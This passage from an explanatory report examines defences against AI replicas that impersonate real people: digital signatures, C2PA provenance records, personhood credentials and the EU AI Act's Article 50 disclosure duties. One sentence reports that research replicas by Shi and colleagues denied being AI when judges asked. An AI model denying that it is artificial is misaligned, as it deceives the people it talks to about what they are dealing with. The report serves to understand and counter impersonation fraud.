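A digital signature replaces the secret word with a pair of keys. The target keeps the private key on a phone or computer and gives the public key to everyone else. Software then calculates

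**signature = Sign(private key, message)**

**valid or invalid = Verify(public key, message, signature)**

A digital signature depends on every character of the message, so changing "€100" to "€1,000" makes it invalid. An impostor who has seen a thousand signed messages still cannot sign a new one without the private key. The target's complete archive therefore doesn't help a replica forge a signature. Anyone who hears a code word, by contrast, can repeat it.

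Standard signature methods have withstood decades of attempted forgery, and websites and software updates depend on them. The weak points are the devices that hold the keys and the people who decide which keys to trust. A thief with an unlocked phone may be able to sign as its owner. If an impostor persuades the judge to accept a new public key, for example by claiming to have bought a new phone, every later signature from the impostor will look valid. The judge should confirm a new key in person or by calling back.

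A valid signature does not show that the target wrote the message. A manager who lets a replica answer her e-mail could also let it use her signing key, and her colleagues would receive correctly signed messages that she had never read.

#### Where a file came from

Photographs, recordings and videos can carry a signed provenance record, which describes how the file was made and changed. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program attaches the record and a hash, a short number calculated from the file's contents, and signs both. Anyone can later recalculate the hash to check whether the file still matches its record.

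The record is only as reliable as its signer. It can show that a particular camera recorded a picture, but the camera may have been pointed at a screen showing a fake. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got the camera to sign an image it had not taken.

A missing provenance record is very weak evidence that a recording is fake, because many genuine recordings never had one, and taking a screenshot or uploading a file to some websites removes it. Provenance records are therefore more useful to a newspaper that wants to prove its own footage is genuine than to a parent who receives an unsigned voice message from an unknown number.

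### Credentials that prove a caller is a person

*Personhood credentials* (2024) describes a digital certificate in which an issuer states that it believes the holder is a real person to whom it has not already given one. A website can ask for the credential without learning the person's name. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such systems, describes existing forms, including a blockchain network whose members pass a Turing test and an approach that uses the pattern of the iris.

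Such credentials could make mass impersonation harder. If a messaging service allowed only a few accounts per credential, a fraudster would need thousands of credentials to run 10,000 replicas.

These credentials do much less against someone who imitates one particular person. A fraudster is a real person, so he can hold a valid credential of his own and still claim to be Paul. He can also buy or borrow somebody else's, or let a replica write from an account that he verified himself. A credential could establish who is calling only if it were tied to a name or an existing contact, which would give up some of the privacy it was meant to protect. The two papers deal mainly with design, so they offer no evidence of how many impersonations the credentials would prevent.

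### The duty to disclose

A law can also require those who make or use an AI system to disclose it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act does this for *providers*, who develop a system and offer it under their own name, and *deployers*, who use one professionally. Three of the article's duties are the most relevant to replicas.

| Duty | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
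| Put machine-readable marks in synthetic sound, images, video and text | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before 2 August |
| Label deepfakes, and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, so that people can notice | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

The December date comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The extension covers only the machine-readable marks and does not postpone deployers' duties, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out. Authorities can fine offenders up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply. It generally requires several layers of marking as well as labels on deepfakes, according to the law firm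 Faegre Drinker (2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads these rules, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively. The definition of a deepfake covers images, sound and video, but not text. The Commission explicitly includes digital replicas of real people, but a replica that only answers private e-mails in the target's style is not a deepfake, however convincing it is.

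Such a replica can still fall under the duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI. Under the Commission's interpretation, an AI agent that handles correspondence must disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for. The manager's replica would have to do this in its e-mails, unless she properly reviewed and sent each reply herself. A system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks. Shi and colleagues' replicas denied being AI when judges asked, but the Act exempts systems used only for scientific research.

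People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes do not have deployers' duties. The Commission's examples of this exemption include private individuals who make deepfakes and share them on social media. Other laws, such as fraud and defamation law, still apply to them, and the provider still has to mark the output.

#### Why disclosure binds honest operators more

A fraudster who makes a regular income from cloned voices would probably count as a professional user under the Commission's definition, so the duty to label deepfakes would formally cover him. But a label would ruin the fraud, and he already risks prison, so he has little reason to fear a fine for leaving it out. He may also be abroad or impossible to identify. The duty is more likely to influence a company that sells replicas openly, because it can be identified and located and could lose customers.

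A label is therefore good evidence that a voice is synthetic, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that the caller is genuine. If real calls are never labelled as AI and fraudsters label 1% of theirs, a real call is only about 1.01 times (1 / 0.99) as likely to be unlabelled as a fraudulent one. People who expect labels might even trust an unlabelled fake more than they otherwise would.

For honest uses, disclosure can prevent the false belief altogether. With disclosure, the manager's colleagues would know she had not read their messages, and a customer would know that the friendly voice on the line was not an employee's.

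The duty on providers can also affect some fraudsters, because a commercial service may mark their output even if they don't want it to. The political consultant behind the fake Biden calls paid for a recording made with such a service. These marks could help investigators identify the service that produced a recording, if the marks survive the phone line and the fraudster has not used software modified to leave them out. Someone who answers the phone cannot hear a machine-readable mark, so they would still have to call back.
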